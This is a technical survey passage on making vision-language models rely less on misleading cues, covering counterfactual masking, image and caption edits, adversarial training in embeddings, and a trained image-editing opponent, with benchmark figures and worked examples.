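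Every model tested did much worse on the new division. The winner of the 2016 VQA challenge scored 59.7% on VQA v2 and 36.3% on VQA-CP v2, which contains the same questions divided in the new way. The models of that time chose from a fixed list of frequent answers and had no large language model, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about current models.

Some of what a model infers from the question alone is useful. *Counterfactual VQA* (Niu, Tang and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes the bad habit of answering "yellow" for every banana from the useful knowledge that a "what color" question calls for a colour. A remedy that weakens all influence of the question would weaken that knowledge along with the bad habit.

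### Masking the evidence

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Samples Synthesizing for Robust Visual Question Answering*, produced changed-answer samples without any image generation. Their starting point is UpDn, a model that detects objects in the picture and represents each by a list of numbers. For the question about the tie, with the answer "green", the method works as follows:

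1. Train on the original sample as usual.
2. Find the nouns in the question and answer, and shortlist the detected objects whose category names are closest to them in meaning.
3. Score each shortlisted object by its effect on the answer. The score is *s* = (∇*P*)ᵀ**1**, where *P* is the probability of "green" and ∇*P* lists how fast *P* changes with each number that represents the object. Multiplying by a vector of ones just adds these up.
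4. Take objects from the top of the ranking until their share of the total of exp(*s*) exceeds 65%. With invented scores of 2, 1, 0.2 and 0, the first object has 60% of the total and the first two have 82%, so the method takes two.
5. Delete these objects from the image.
6. Show the model only the deleted objects. If "green" is among its top answers, those objects presumably contained the evidence, and the image without them gets the label "not green".
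7. Train on the masked sample too.

For about half the samples, chosen at random, the method masks the question instead. It keeps the opening words, such as "what color", and hides the highest-scoring word among the rest.

The label "not green" lowers the target score for "green" without raising the score of any other answer. If "green" was the only accepted answer, the target becomes zero for every answer on the list. The method therefore removes the evidence for the old answer without supplying evidence for a new one. It also falls between hand-designed and searched alterations, since people fixed the rule but the rule uses the model's own gradients to select which objects to remove.

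On its own, the method raised UpDn's accuracy on VQA-CP v2 only slightly, from 39.68% to 41.16%. It worked much better on top of LMH, which trains UpDn together with a second model that sees only the question. LMH combines the two models' predictions during training, so UpDn gains little from learning what the question alone already predicts. Masking raised LMH's accuracy from 52.45% to 58.95% on VQA-CP v2 but lowered it from 61.64% to 59.91% on VQA v2.

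A year later, *Counterfactual Samples Synthesizing and Training for Robust Visual Question Answering* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) fixed two weaknesses. Detected objects often overlap, so a second box around the man's chest could still show the tie. The new version therefore deletes any object that overlaps a deleted one by 60% or more. It also replaces the all-or-nothing label with a graded one. If the model gives "green" a probability of 0.8 from the deleted objects alone, the masked image gets a target of 0.2 for "green".

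The extension also adds a contrastive loss, which trains the model to give similar predictions for matching samples and different predictions for mismatched ones. It pairs each original sample with another that has the same question type and answer. The mismatched samples are masked versions of that partner and some random mismatches. LMH then reached 61.66% on VQA-CP v2 and 62.37% on VQA v2, which eliminated the drop in accuracy on the ordinary dataset. A variant of the contrastive loss also raised plain UpDn to 56.55% on VQA-CP v2.

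### Whether the models learned to look

Niu and colleagues refuse to compare their own method with these results because generated samples change the training priors, while VQA-CP is meant to test what a model does after training on skewed ones. The objection is right about the comparison but weak against the method, since someone who wants a working model has good reason to change a skewed training set. It does show that a model may score high on VQA-CP either because it learned to use the picture or because the new samples moved the training answers closer to the test answers.

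The second explanation is plausible because of how the test works. Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, point out that the answer frequencies in the VQA-CP test set are roughly the inverse of those in training. If 80% of the training answers to some type of question are "yes", most of the masked copies will say "not yes", and this pushes the model towards "no", the common answer in the test. Teney and colleagues built a guesser that sees no picture and simply prefers whichever answers were rare in training. Its scores are in the last row, in percent:

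| Method | VQA-CP v2, all | Yes/no | Number | Other | VQA v2, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 39.74 | 42.27 | 11.93 | 46.05 | 63.48 |
| LMH | 52.45 | 69.81 | 44.46 | 45.54 | 61.64 |
| LMH with masking (2020) | 58.95 | 84.37 | 49.42 | 48.21 | 59.91 |
| LMH with the 2021 extension | 61.66 | 90.20 | 54.42 | 48.69 | 62.37 |
| Inverted guesses | 31.81 | 83.25 | 49.30 | 0.02 | 27.52 |

The 2020 method does about as well as the guesser on yes-or-no and number questions. Teney and colleagues recommend looking only at the "other" questions, where guessing fails. The masking improved LMH by 2.7 points on those questions, a real gain but much smaller than the headline figure of 6.5.

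They also criticise two common practices, both of which Chen and colleagues followed in 2020. One is choosing a method's settings by accuracy on the test set. The other is checking ordinary accuracy by training a fresh copy of the model on VQA v2, where the answers are more balanced and any tendency to invert them has less effect. Teney and colleagues show how much lost accuracy the second practice can hide, using a simple method that pairs questions with random images and lowers the score of the right answer. On questions held out from the VQA-CP training set, this method cut accuracy from 64.7% to 54.2%. After retraining on VQA v2, the loss appeared to be only 2.7 points. They did not test the masking method, whose loss of 1.7 points on VQA v2 was also measured on a retrained copy and may be an underestimate.

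*A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) examined two methods that train a model to rely on the image regions people marked as important. One method, HINT, raised UpDn's accuracy on VQA-CP v2 from 40.1% to 48.2%. It reached 48.0% with deliberately irrelevant regions and 48.1% with random ones. Without using any regions, adding a loss that pushed all answers towards zero on a fixed 1% of the training data gave 48.9%. The gain apparently came from disrupting what the models had memorised.

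Shrestha and colleagues did not test the masking method either, but the resemblance is worrying because many masked samples also have a target of zero for every answer. However, masking improved plain UpDn by only 1.5 points, while the zero target alone improved it by almost nine, so the two cannot work in quite the same way. The obvious control would be to mask random objects. The closest comparison is in the 2021 paper, which used either carefully masked samples or random mismatches in the contrastive loss. Accuracy was 59.54% without the contrastive loss, 60.74% with random mismatches and 61.13% with masked samples, so most of the gain did not depend on finding the right object.

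Chen and colleagues partly answered the critics. Their 2021 paper reports "other" questions separately, as Teney and colleagues advised, and the gap between VQA v2 and VQA-CP v2 on those questions shrinks from 9.5 points for LMH to 6.35 with the extension. But the VQA v2 figure still comes from a retrained copy of the model. They also measured whether the objects that most influenced an answer were related to the question. In 2020, the masking raised LMH's score on this measure from 29.67 to 33.43. In the 2021 results, which use a different scale, the original masking of both images and questions lowered the score from 17.81 to 16.54. Masking images alone raised it slightly, to 18.14, and the improved masking of both raised it to 18.81.

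The results on GQA-OOD, a dataset that separates rare answers from common ones but does not invert their frequencies, are a fairer estimate of what masking achieved than the large gains on VQA-CP. Plain UpDn scored 42.9% on rare answers and 49.5% on common ones. LMH with the full extension scored 42.9% and 47.0%, so it did no better than the plain model on rare answers, where it should have helped most. Adding the extension directly to UpDn raised accuracy slightly, to 44.2% on rare answers and 50.0% on common ones.

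### Editing the picture and the caption together

Masking suits models that represent a picture as a list of detected objects. In *Exposing and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2023), Kim, Koepke and colleagues edited the pictures themselves. They study retrieval, in which a model searches a collection of sentences for the one that best fits a picture. CLIP had learned to associate dogs in snow with frisbees. When the researchers removed the frisbee from a photograph, CLIP still returned "Two dogs sharing a frisbee in their mouth in the snow."

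To make such pictures, they cut out all objects of one class and let an inpainting model, which fills holes in images, paint over the gap. Three rules keep the result usable:

- The cut may cover less than 40% of any object that should stay.
- If it would cover more than 80% of another object, that object goes too.
- The cut must be smaller than 70% of the picture.

Each edited picture needs a matching caption for training. Kim and colleagues tried listing the remaining objects in a template, generating a new caption with a captioning model, and deleting the phrase that names the missing object. Deleting the phrase turns "Two dogs fighting over a frisbee" into "Two dogs fighting over", which is ungrammatical but no longer false.

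Their metric, ODmAP@k, scores the first *k* sentences that the model retrieves for an edited picture. A sentence counts as correct only if it mentions objects that remain and none that were removed. The score is the mean average precision, a standard retrieval measure that gives more credit for correct sentences near the top. One edited picture shows a horse jumping a hurdle, with the rider removed. CLIP's first two sentences for it both wrongly mentioned a rider. After training on the edited pairs, the model's first two sentences described only a horse and an obstacle.

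Kim and colleagues report significant gains on this metric and on ordinary retrieval for all three models they trained, including CLIP. The gains on ordinary retrieval matter more because the metric uses pictures from the same inpainting process as the training data, so a model could score better on it by learning that a smudged patch means something is missing.

COCO-Counterfactuals, a dataset that Le, Lal and Howard released in 2023, avoids part of this problem. They changed one noun in each caption and used a text-to-image diffusion model to generate a picture for both versions, keeping the rest of the scene similar. Each caption matches only its own picture. Because both pictures are synthetic, a model cannot identify the one with unusual content by whether it looks generated. Later datasets are far larger. *CF-VLM* (2025) uses over two million counterfactual image-text pairs, with four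 altered versions of each original, each changing a single attribute such as colour, pose or number.

*RaVL*, by Varma and colleagues (2024), criticizes most earlier remedies for working on whole images when the misleading cue is often a small region. It groups image regions to find the features that contribute to a model's errors, then trains the model with a loss that applies to those regions. The criticism is strong against methods that swap in a random image, because the swap changes everything at once and gives the model no information about which part mattered. It is weaker against local edits, which change one object and leave the rest. But a local edit only helps if someone chose the right object, and Kim and colleagues can only remove objects named in their list of classes, so they would miss a hospital's mark in the corner of an X-ray.

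### Captions that are wrong by one word

Editing text takes much less work than editing images. A hard-negative caption is nearly identical to the true one but false, such as "a horse on the left of a hurdle" for a picture with the horse on the right. Models like CLIP need to train on such captions because ordinary training mostly requires them to tell a picture's caption from captions of unrelated pictures, which they can do by matching a few nouns.

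However, training on hard negatives can also make a model reject harmless rewordings, as Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues found in *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* (2024). This is probably because every slightly altered caption in such training data is false, so a model can learn to reject small changes without learning which ones alter the meaning. Kamath and colleagues reduced the problem by training on both false near-copies and true rewordings.

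The same method appears in other fields. *Target-oriented Multimodal Sentiment Classification with Counterfactual-enhanced Debiasing* (2025) trains a model to judge the feeling that a post expresses towards a person or thing. One set of edits reverses the feeling in the text and alters the image to match. Another changes incidental words and leaves the feeling unchanged. These edits correspond to the second and third rows of the green tie table.

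### Training a current model on edited pairs

The best recent test of the idea is *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (Sun, Ji and colleagues, 2026), which trained Qwen3.5-4B on pairs of original and edited images. For each multiple-choice question, one AI model picks a wrong option that a single local edit could make correct and writes the instruction for that edit. An image editor carries it out, and another model checks that the answer has changed and the rest of the scene has not. Sun and colleagues kept 2,959 of 5,079 candidates, using 2,365 pairs for training and 594 for testing.

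The method uses distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher's probabilities. The teacher is a slowly updated copy of the student that also receives a hint about the answer. The student writes a response, and training compares the two models' probabilities at each token, once with the original image and once with the edited one.

A further loss compares how the two models react to the edit. It divides each answer's probability under the original image by its probability under the edited image, and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose only "green" and "red" are possible, and the edit turns a green tie red:

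| | "Green", original | "Green", edited | Rescaled ratios, green and red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.988 and 0.012 |
| Student | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.727 and 0.273 |

The student's output changed with the edit, but not enough. The KL divergence between the two sets of ratios is 0.62, and training reduces it. If the student favoured "green" by the same factor in both images, that factor would cancel out of the ratio. The loss therefore corrects only the student's response to the picture. The ordinary comparison with the teacher has to correct any constant preference for the familiar answer.

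The main score, the share of pairs in which the model answers correctly for both images, rose from 47.6% to 65.8%, and average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks rose from 77.3% to 81.0%. With the same teacher and hint, training on the original images alone gave a main score of 60.6%, and adding the edited images without the ratio loss gave 59.1%. The model apparently needed an explicit signal about how its answer should change between the original and edited images.

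As a check, Sun and colleagues also replaced the question with one about an unedited part of the picture. The score rose from 59.9% to 73.6%, so the model did not simply learn to change its answer whenever a picture looked edited. Kamath and colleagues' finding makes this check essential, but the older work on masking did not include a similar one.

However, much of the gain may come from better visual perception in general, rather than from less reliance on familiar answers. Before training, the model did better on the edited images (79.5%) than on the originals (62.0%), the opposite of what happened with the animals' legs. This is probably because the instructions rule out edits too small to see, while many of the original questions concern fine details. Most of the improvement was on the originals, where accuracy rose by 16 points, compared with three for the edited images. If success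 on one image were independent of success on the other, these accuracies would predict pair scores of 49.2% before training and 64.7% after, close to the actual scores.

Choosing what to edit remains a problem. Sun and colleagues let a model pick any option that is easy to make true, whether or not the student model relies on a misleading link there. *RePair* (2026) instead bases its edits on the model's actual mistakes. When a retrieval model returns the wrong item, a second model writes an instruction for the smallest change that would make that item correct. An editor then produces several versions, and the method selects one for training. One can also train the image editor itself to look for damaging changes.

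The supply of edits may be the tighter limit. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) reports that unambiguous counterfactual images, such as animals with an unusual number of legs, are still hard to generate. The failures are consistent with a bias toward familiar attributes in image generators, although some were due to ambiguity or poor image quality. If generators share the biases of the models they help to train, filtering will most often discard the strangest pictures, which are the most useful for training a strongly biased model. The study also regenerates the ordinary pictures with the same image model, so that style does not reveal which ones are unusual.

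## The case for worst-case noise in the model's internal representations

False captions and counterfactual edits both require guessing what misleads the model, so the training data omits misleading inputs that nobody thought of.

The alternative is to compute the alteration from the model's own gradients, which measure how fast the loss would change with each of the numbers that represent an input. A search uses these gradients to find a small change that raises the loss a lot, and the model then trains on the changed input with the original correct answer. Researchers call such a change an adversarial perturbation, and the method adversarial training. It requires no captions, no image editor and no theory about what the model has wrongly learned. The search runs again for every batch, so the perturbations adapt as the model changes.

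### Training on the worst case

The standard formulation comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), who studied image classifiers in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

min over *θ* of E[ max over *δ* in *S* of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ]

Here *θ* is the model's weights, *x* an input, *y* its right answer, *L* the loss and E the average over the training data. *S* is the set of allowed changes, usually all those that alter no number by more than a radius *ε*. The inner part looks for the allowed change *δ* with the highest loss, and the outer part adjusts the weights to minimize that loss. If *S* contained only zero change, this would be ordinary training.

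Projected gradient descent is the usual method for the inner part, although here it climbs. It repeats one update a few times:

*δ* ← Π( *δ* + *α* · sign(∇*L*) )

The gradient ∇*L* gives the rate at which the loss changes with each number in the input. The sign function reduces each rate to +1 or −1, so every number moves by the same step size *α* in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π then limits each number's total change to *ε* in either direction. Mądry and colleagues used signs because they make the step size easier to choose. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, they took seven steps with *α* = 2 and *ε* = 8.

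Such a search may stop at a local peak and miss the worst change. To check, Mądry and colleagues started the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The searches ended far apart but at very similar losses, which suggests that one search does about as well as many. They also found that a single large step is a poor substitute for the search when the radius is large. Networks trained on one-step noise learned to handle that noise but had no resistance to the longer search. When the radius is small, the loss is often close enough to a straight line that one step works fairly well.

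This formulation is attractive because a small worst-case loss guarantees that no change in *S* can mislead the model, including changes nobody imagined. In practice the loss doesn't get that small. Their best CIFAR-10 network got only 45.8% of images right under a 20-step search. The guarantee also doesn't cover changes outside *S*, which turns out to be the main difficulty for false captions.

Researchers still use this approach for models that match images with text. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the same two-part training to CLIP, adding noise to the images and updating only the image encoder.

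### VILLA: noise on both inputs

This kind of search is hard to apply to text because a word can't be changed by a small amount, as a pixel's brightness can. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) avoided this problem in *FreeLB* by adding noise to the word embeddings, which can take any value. This raised the score of the language model BERT-base on GLUE, a set of language tests, from 78.3 to 79.4.

Gan, Chen and colleagues (2020) extended the idea to images and text in *Large-Scale Adversarial Training for Vision-and-Language Representation Learning*. Their method, VILLA, builds mainly on UNITER, a model that receives word embeddings together with lists of numbers for the objects a detector found in the picture. VILLA adds noise to one modality at a time and leaves the information about positions alone. Its training loss has three parts:

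- the ordinary loss on the unaltered sample
- the loss with the worst image noise, plus the loss with the worst text noise
- a penalty on the difference between the predictions with and without noise, which adds the KL divergences in both directions

The third part resembles the consistency loss that Cai and colleagues use with hand-written alterations, but its weight is between 1 and 2, compared with their 0.01. The search for noise is also designed to increase this penalty, so it favors noise that shifts the model's confidence as well as noise that makes its answer wrong.

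Searching for the noise in *K* steps requires *K* forward and backward passes through the network, and the usual form of adversarial training updates the weights only on the final noise. However, the backward pass that gives the gradient for the noise can also give the gradient for the weights with almost no extra computation. VILLA follows FreeLB in averaging the weight gradients from every step and updating the weights once, so with three steps, each sample contributes three versions to the update. Researchers call this "free" adversarial training because it reuses the passes needed to find the noise, but it still takes more computation than ordinary training. Gan and colleagues put the total at *K* times as much, and they used three steps. To save time, they trained the large UNITER normally for 425,000 training steps and added noise only for the last 75,000.

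VILLA raised the large UNITER's score from 74.02% to 74.87% on VQA v2 and from 62.8% to 65.7% on VCR, a harder test in which the model must choose both an answer and the reason for it. The gains were small but consistent across six kinds of task. For the smaller UNITER, the average score rose by 0.51 points with noise only in pre-training, 0.82 with noise only in fine-tuning and 1.15 with both.

Two of their comparisons are relevant to misleading links. In the first, fine-tuning the smaller UNITER with FreeLB's noise alone raised accuracy on VQA v2 from 72.70% to 72.82%, and adding the penalty raised it to 73.29%, so most of the gain on that test came from the penalty. In the second, adding noise to only the image or only the text gave 73.50% either way, and adding it to both gave 73.59%, so the choice of modality hardly matters for general accuracy.

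Gan and colleagues aimed to improve general accuracy. They mention an earlier method for stopping models from relying on learned associations instead of the image, and call it "entirely different" from their own. When they trained LXMERT, another model, with noise, its accuracy fell on the training data and rose on new data. One would expect this result from a method that reduces memorisation in general.

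### Noise does not correct skewed answers

The same group soon tested whether VILLA helps with harder questions. Li, Gan and Liu (2020), in *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Vision-and-Language Pre-trained Models*, compared it with plain UNITER on ten tests, including these (percent correct, except in the last row):

| Test | UNITER-base | VILLA-base | UNITER-large | VILLA-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
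| VQA v2 | 72.70 | 73.59 | 73.82 | 74.69 |
| Reworded questions | 64.56 | 65.35 | 67.64 | 68.16 |
| GQA | 59.99 | 60.26 | 60.30 | 61.38 |
| GQA-OOD | 53.43 | 54.11 | 53.65 | 55.26 |
| VQA-CP v2 | 46.93 | 46.39 | 50.98 | 49.10 |
| Answers changed after removal of an irrelevant object | 8.47 | 7.07 | 8.20 | 6.70 |

VILLA made the models' answers slightly more consistent when someone reworded the question or removed an irrelevant object from the image. On VQA-CP v2, where the common answers differ between training and testing, it did worse than the plain model at both sizes. Methods can score well on that test by favoring answers that were rare in training, so a lower score is weak evidence of harm. GQA-OOD is a fairer test, but VILLA's gain on it was only about half a point larger than on ordinary GQA.

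Li and colleagues suggest that small, local noise is too weak to counter such a skew. Another, simpler reason is that every noisy copy keeps the label of its original. If 80% of the training answers to some type of question are "yes", so are 80% of the answers for the noisy copies, and the model can still do well on them by answering from the question type. Counterfactual edits discourage this habit because they change the answer, which small noise is designed not to do.

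MANGO replaces the search for damaging noise with a small network that learns to generate it from random numbers. Combined with random masking of words and image regions, it did better than VILLA on most of the tests. Without the masking, MANGO's noise barely changed accuracy on VQA-CP v2, which fits the simpler explanation. Accuracy went from 47.29% to 47.38% with noise applied to images, and to 47.09% with noise applied to text.

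### Noise only on the irrelevant modality

Cai and colleagues use the same kind of search to reduce modality interference. In photo labelling, the text should not determine the answer, so they find the text noise that most disrupts the model's answers and train the model to answer correctly despite it. In their causal graph, adding hand-written sentences intervenes on the text itself, while adding noise intervenes one stage later, on the text's embeddings.

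Write the model's sequence of image and text embeddings as a table of numbers *E*, with one row per token. The noise *δ* is a table of the same size. A modality mask *M*, which contains a 1 wherever noise may go and a 0 everywhere else, confines it to the irrelevant modality:

*Ẽ* = *E* + *δ* ⊙ *M*

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying the two tables entry by entry. The mask depends on the type of sample:

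| Sample | Image embeddings | Text embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph question | unchanged | noise |
| Written question | noise | unchanged |
| Ordinary picture question | unchanged | unchanged |

The ordinary samples get no noise because both of their inputs are relevant. For photograph questions, the mask as described covers all of the text, including the question and the answer options, which the model needs. Only the small radius keeps the noise from changing the question's meaning.

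The mask also limits what this method can fix. When a model reports a fire hydrant because it sees a street, the misleading cue and the missing object both belong to the image. A mask that separates image from text cannot add noise to the street and spare the place where a hydrant would be. This worst-case noise therefore addresses distraction and contradiction between the two inputs, but can only indirectly affect learned pairings within one input.

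The search starts from random noise and repeats this update:

*δ* ← Π( *δ* + *α* · ∇*L* )

Unlike Mądry and colleagues, Cai and colleagues use the raw gradient instead of its sign. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, they use a radius of 0.001, a step size of 0.1 and two steps. For the 13-billion-parameter version, they use a radius of 0.0001.

After the search, the model trains on a combined loss:

*L*(total) = *L*(supervised) + *L*(adversarial) + *λ* · *L*(consistency)

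The full method keeps the hand-designed alterations and adds noise. Its supervised loss is the main loss from training on those alterations, and its adversarial loss is the same kind of loss on noisy versions of the originals and the hand-altered copies. The consistency loss keeps its weight *λ* of 0.01 but now covers the noisy versions too. The teapot photograph can therefore appear with the plain question, with the false sentence about a vase, or with noise added to either text, and the answer is "teapot" in all four cases.

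### One update worked through

Suppose the noise starts at zero, and the loss rises at a rate of 0.02 with one number in a text embedding and 0.004 with another. Multiplying these rates by the step size of 0.1 gives steps of 0.002 and 0.0004. The first step exceeds the radius of 0.001, so the projection cuts it to 0.001. The second stays at 0.0004.

A sign update would move both numbers by 0.1, a hundred times the radius, and the projection would cut both to 0.001. VILLA uses a third rule. It divides the gradient by its overall length and limits the length of the noise as a whole, not each number separately. With the same radius and step size, the three rules give:

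| Rule | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of the gradient | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Raw gradient (Cai and colleagues) | 0.001 | 0.0004 |
| Gradient divided by its length (VILLA) | 0.00098 | 0.0002 |

If the gradients stay the same, a second raw step takes the second number to 0.0008, still short of the limit. A second step changes nothing under the other two rules, because they reached their limits with the first.

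With raw gradients, the noise moves less as the model becomes more confident, whereas with signs or a fixed length it moves equally far on every sample. For the loss −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability of the right answer, the gradient is proportional to 1 − *p*, all else equal, so a sample with *p* = 0.99 gets steps 70 times smaller than one with *p* = 0.3.

The real search starts each number at a random draw rather than at zero. The draws have a standard deviation of 0.001, the same as the radius, so about a third fall outside the limit and the first projection cuts them back. On a sample that the model already answers with confidence, two small steps may barely move the noise from its random start, so the supposedly worst-case noise might still be close to random. This makes a comparison with purely random noise essential. The rule could still be a reasonable choice, since it concentrates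 the damage on samples where the irrelevant modality has some influence.

### Why such small changes could help

A change of 0.001 sounds negligible, but there are a great many numbers to change. For small noise, the loss changes by approximately

Σᵢ *g*ᵢ · *δ*ᵢ

where *g*ᵢ is the gradient for number *i*. If no *δ*ᵢ may exceed *ε*, the largest possible rise is *ε* · Σᵢ |*g*ᵢ|. Take a text of 100 tokens with 4,096 numbers each, the width of LLaVA-1.5-7B's embeddings, and suppose that every gradient has a size of 0.001. The worst noise then raises the loss by 0.001 × 0.001 × 409,600, or about 0.41. That would cut the probability of the right answer by a third. Two raw steps from zero would reach only 0.0002 on each number and raise the loss by about 0.08, a fifth of the possible rise.

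The formula also implies that training on the worst noise roughly amounts to adding *ε* · Σᵢ |*g*ᵢ| to the loss. This term penalizes the model according to how strongly its answer depends on the embeddings that receive the noise, and the mask limits the penalty to the irrelevant modality. The best argument for the method is that it discourages dependence on the text in general, rather than on any particular false sentence.

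But the penalty applies only very close to the training samples. A false sentence adds tokens to the sequence, so it is outside the set of allowed changes. Even replacing one word with another would probably change its embedding by far more than 0.001 per number. A model's answer can be stable around the embeddings for "vase" and around those for "teapot", and still change somewhere between the two. The guarantee from the work on image classifiers therefore doesn't cover false captions. To resist them, the model has to become less dependent on the text over a much wider range than the search explored, and only tests can show whether that happens. Cai and colleagues describe adversarial training as a practical but partial solution, for much the same reason.

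The noise adds little on the alterations that were already in the training data. LLaVA-1.5-7B labelled 98.1% of the Mini-ImageNet photographs correctly under misleading descriptions after training on hand-designed alterations, and 98.5% with noise as well. On OpenBookQA with an unrelated photograph, noise raised accuracy from 77.2% to 81.0%, but the consistency loss without noise raised it to 81.6%. InstructBLIP-13B scored only 9.3% on Mini-ImageNet with misleading descriptions after training on hand-designed alterations alone. Noise raised that to 80.9%, but the KL penalty without noise raised it to 98.7%. If the noise is worth adding, it must be because it helps on inputs that the designers did not include.

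### Removing the mask

To test the mask, Cai and colleagues trained a version of LLaVA-1.5-7B with noise on both modalities in every kind of sample, including the ordinary picture questions. "Visual questions" in this table is the overall accuracy on three multiple-choice benchmarks that require the picture and the text. All figures are in percent:

| Training | Visual questions | OpenBookQA, random pixels | OpenBookQA, unrelated photograph | OpenBookQA, screenshot |
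|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8 | 62.4 | 56.4 | 50.2 |
| Hand-designed alterations only | 65.6 | 78.6 | 77.2 | 78.0 |
| Full method without the mask | 61.5 | 79.5 | 78.1 | 62.7 |
| Full method with the mask | 66.8 | 81.8 | 81.0 | 81.8 |

(Another of their tables gives 81.2% for the last figure.)

Without the mask, the model did worse on visual questions than before any training. On written questions with an app screenshot attached, a distraction that was not in the training data, it scored 62.7%, compared with 81.8% with the mask. It was also 15 points below the model trained without noise. Noise in the wrong place apparently undid much of the benefit of the hand-designed alterations, though accuracy with an unrelated photograph stayed high.

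Cai and colleagues' explanation is that noise on every embedding damages the model's ability to connect image and text. This is plausible for the visual questions, where both inputs contain evidence. But VILLA also put noise on both inputs of such questions, and its accuracy went up. VILLA perturbs one modality at a time, gives the consistency penalty far more weight and builds on a much smaller model, and any of these might account for the difference. The ablation also makes two changes at once. It adds noise to the input needed to answer the photograph and written questions, and it adds noise to the ordinary samples, which otherwise get none. Testing noise on both modalities but none on the ordinary samples would show which change caused the drop. The results cover a single model, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but a drop of 19 points is hard to dismiss.

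The mask requires someone to know which modality is irrelevant for each training sample. That is easy for photo labelling and written exams, and a designer needs the same knowledge to write a harmless false caption. No such mask exists for a question about a chart with a partly relevant caption. With the noise, designers no longer have to list misleading inputs, but they still have to know which input determines the answer.

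### The number of steps and the computing cost

Cai and colleagues varied the number of search steps from one to five and measured accuracy on the visual questions. Accuracy peaked at two steps for both LLaVA-1.5 models, at 66.82% for the 7-billion-parameter version and 68.37% for the 13-billion one. Four or five steps led to slight losses, especially in the larger model, which they attribute to excessive noise and harder optimisation. The radius is the same for any number of steps, so "excessive" can only mean that the noise came closer to the worst point within it.

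The 66.8% in the table above is the two-step result, the best of five on the same benchmarks. The advantage over hand-designed alterations on visual questions is only 1.2 points, and some of it may come from choosing the best result. The comparison of step counts measures general accuracy, so it doesn't show how many steps work best against interference.

For the computing cost, they compare the method with ordinary fine-tuning. Let *f* be the cost of a forward pass, *b* that of a backward pass and *N* the number of search steps. Their formula for the relative cost is

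(*N*·*f* + 2*f* + *b*) / (*f* + *b*)

The 2*f* is there because the final pass processes both clean and noisy samples. If *b* is about 2*f*, as is usually assumed, the expression becomes (*N* + 4)/3, which is 1.67 for one step and 2 for the two steps in their settings.

The formula gives too low a figure. It counts only a forward pass for each search step, but finding the gradient for the noise also requires a backward pass through the language model. That takes roughly half the compute of a full backward pass because it doesn't require the gradients for the weights. The formula also leaves out the extra backward computation if the final pass covers twice as many samples. With both corrections, the relative compute is about (2*N* + 6)/3, which is 2.7 for one search step and 3.3 for two. The true figure is somewhat lower because the ordinary samples get no noise.

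The measured times on eight A100 processors are lower than this estimate:

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | With noise | With noise and consistency loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 1.5 hours | 3–3.5 hours | 3.5–4 hours |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 4 hours | 6–6.5 hours | 6–6.5 hours |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 10 hours | 13–14 hours | 13–14 hours |

Cai and colleagues attribute the modest increase to the search needing only forward passes through a frozen language model. This conflicts with their description of the training, which updates the language model. A more likely reason is that they keep part of the training state in ordinary memory and move it to the processors as needed. Much of the time for each update is then probably spent moving data, and the noise increases data movement much less than it increases arithmetic. On hardware with enough memory, the relative increase in training time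 could be closer to the one given by the corrected formula.

The noise adds 16 to 20 processor-hours to fine-tuning LLaVA-1.5-7B. That is not much for a single run, and may well cost less than having people write and check thousands of captions. The added time would matter much more in pre-training. There are faster ways to produce the noise. MANGO's generator took 1.44 seconds per training step, compared with 1.92 for VILLA's search.

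The consistency loss without noise is an alternative that takes less compute, adding at most half an hour to LLaVA-1.5-7B's four hours of training. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), an entry in a text-only competition on judging logic separately from content, compared FreeLB's noise with a KL consistency loss on a small model. Both scored 57.53 when combined with the same other methods against bias. For a larger model, the team kept the consistency loss and dropped the noise because of the compute it required.

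## The case for training an image editor to find what misleads the model

False captions and fixed image edits are changes a person can describe, but they become less useful for training as models improve. The misleading descriptions that lower LLaVA-Next-7B's score by 65 points lower Qwen3-VL-8B's by only about two, so Qwen3-VL-8B would learn little from training on them. Noise in the embeddings adapts to the model, but it doesn't correspond to anything a person could describe in a photograph. A second model could in principle learn to edit images in ways that a person could describe and that still mislead the first model. It would be rewarded when the first model answers wrongly and trained again whenever the first model improves.

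Bao, Wang and colleagues (2026) built such a system, called Adversarial Opponent Training (AOT), in *Dynamic Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Multimodal Large Language Models*. The model they want to strengthen, the defender, is Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and its opponent is Qwen-Image-Edit, which alters pictures according to written instructions. Both are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes several attempts, each attempt gets a score, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

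### Teaching the editor what a distractor is

Qwen-Image-Edit is bad at this task without training. When the question was where a bicycle is relative to a boat, and the editor had to add something distracting, it added a bicycle. Bao and colleagues therefore first built a dataset, AOT-SFT, which pairs clean pictures with misleading versions. They started from photographs with questions about spatial relations, taken from a collection called VStar, and proceeded as follows:

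1. Put the photograph on a larger canvas and let an image generator fill in the surroundings, which makes the scene more cluttered. A large model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, describes what to add, under orders not to mention the objects in the question.
2. Discard results that look like collages, look artificial or contain extra copies of the named objects. The same large model does the checking.
3. Keep only the pictures on which the defender answers correctly.
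4. Have the large model propose a distractor, consisting of a box in the picture and a short description of an object to paint there. The box may not touch the named objects, and the description may not contain their names.
5. Paint the object in and ask the defender again. Keep the pair only if the answer is now wrong.

The editor learns from these pairs by ordinary supervised training before the contest begins.

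### One picture through a full round

Bao and colleagues illustrate the problem with a phone and a bottle, where a canister placed nearby makes a model misjudge the phone's position. Suppose the phone is to the left of the bottle, and the editor makes three attempts (the numbers are invented):

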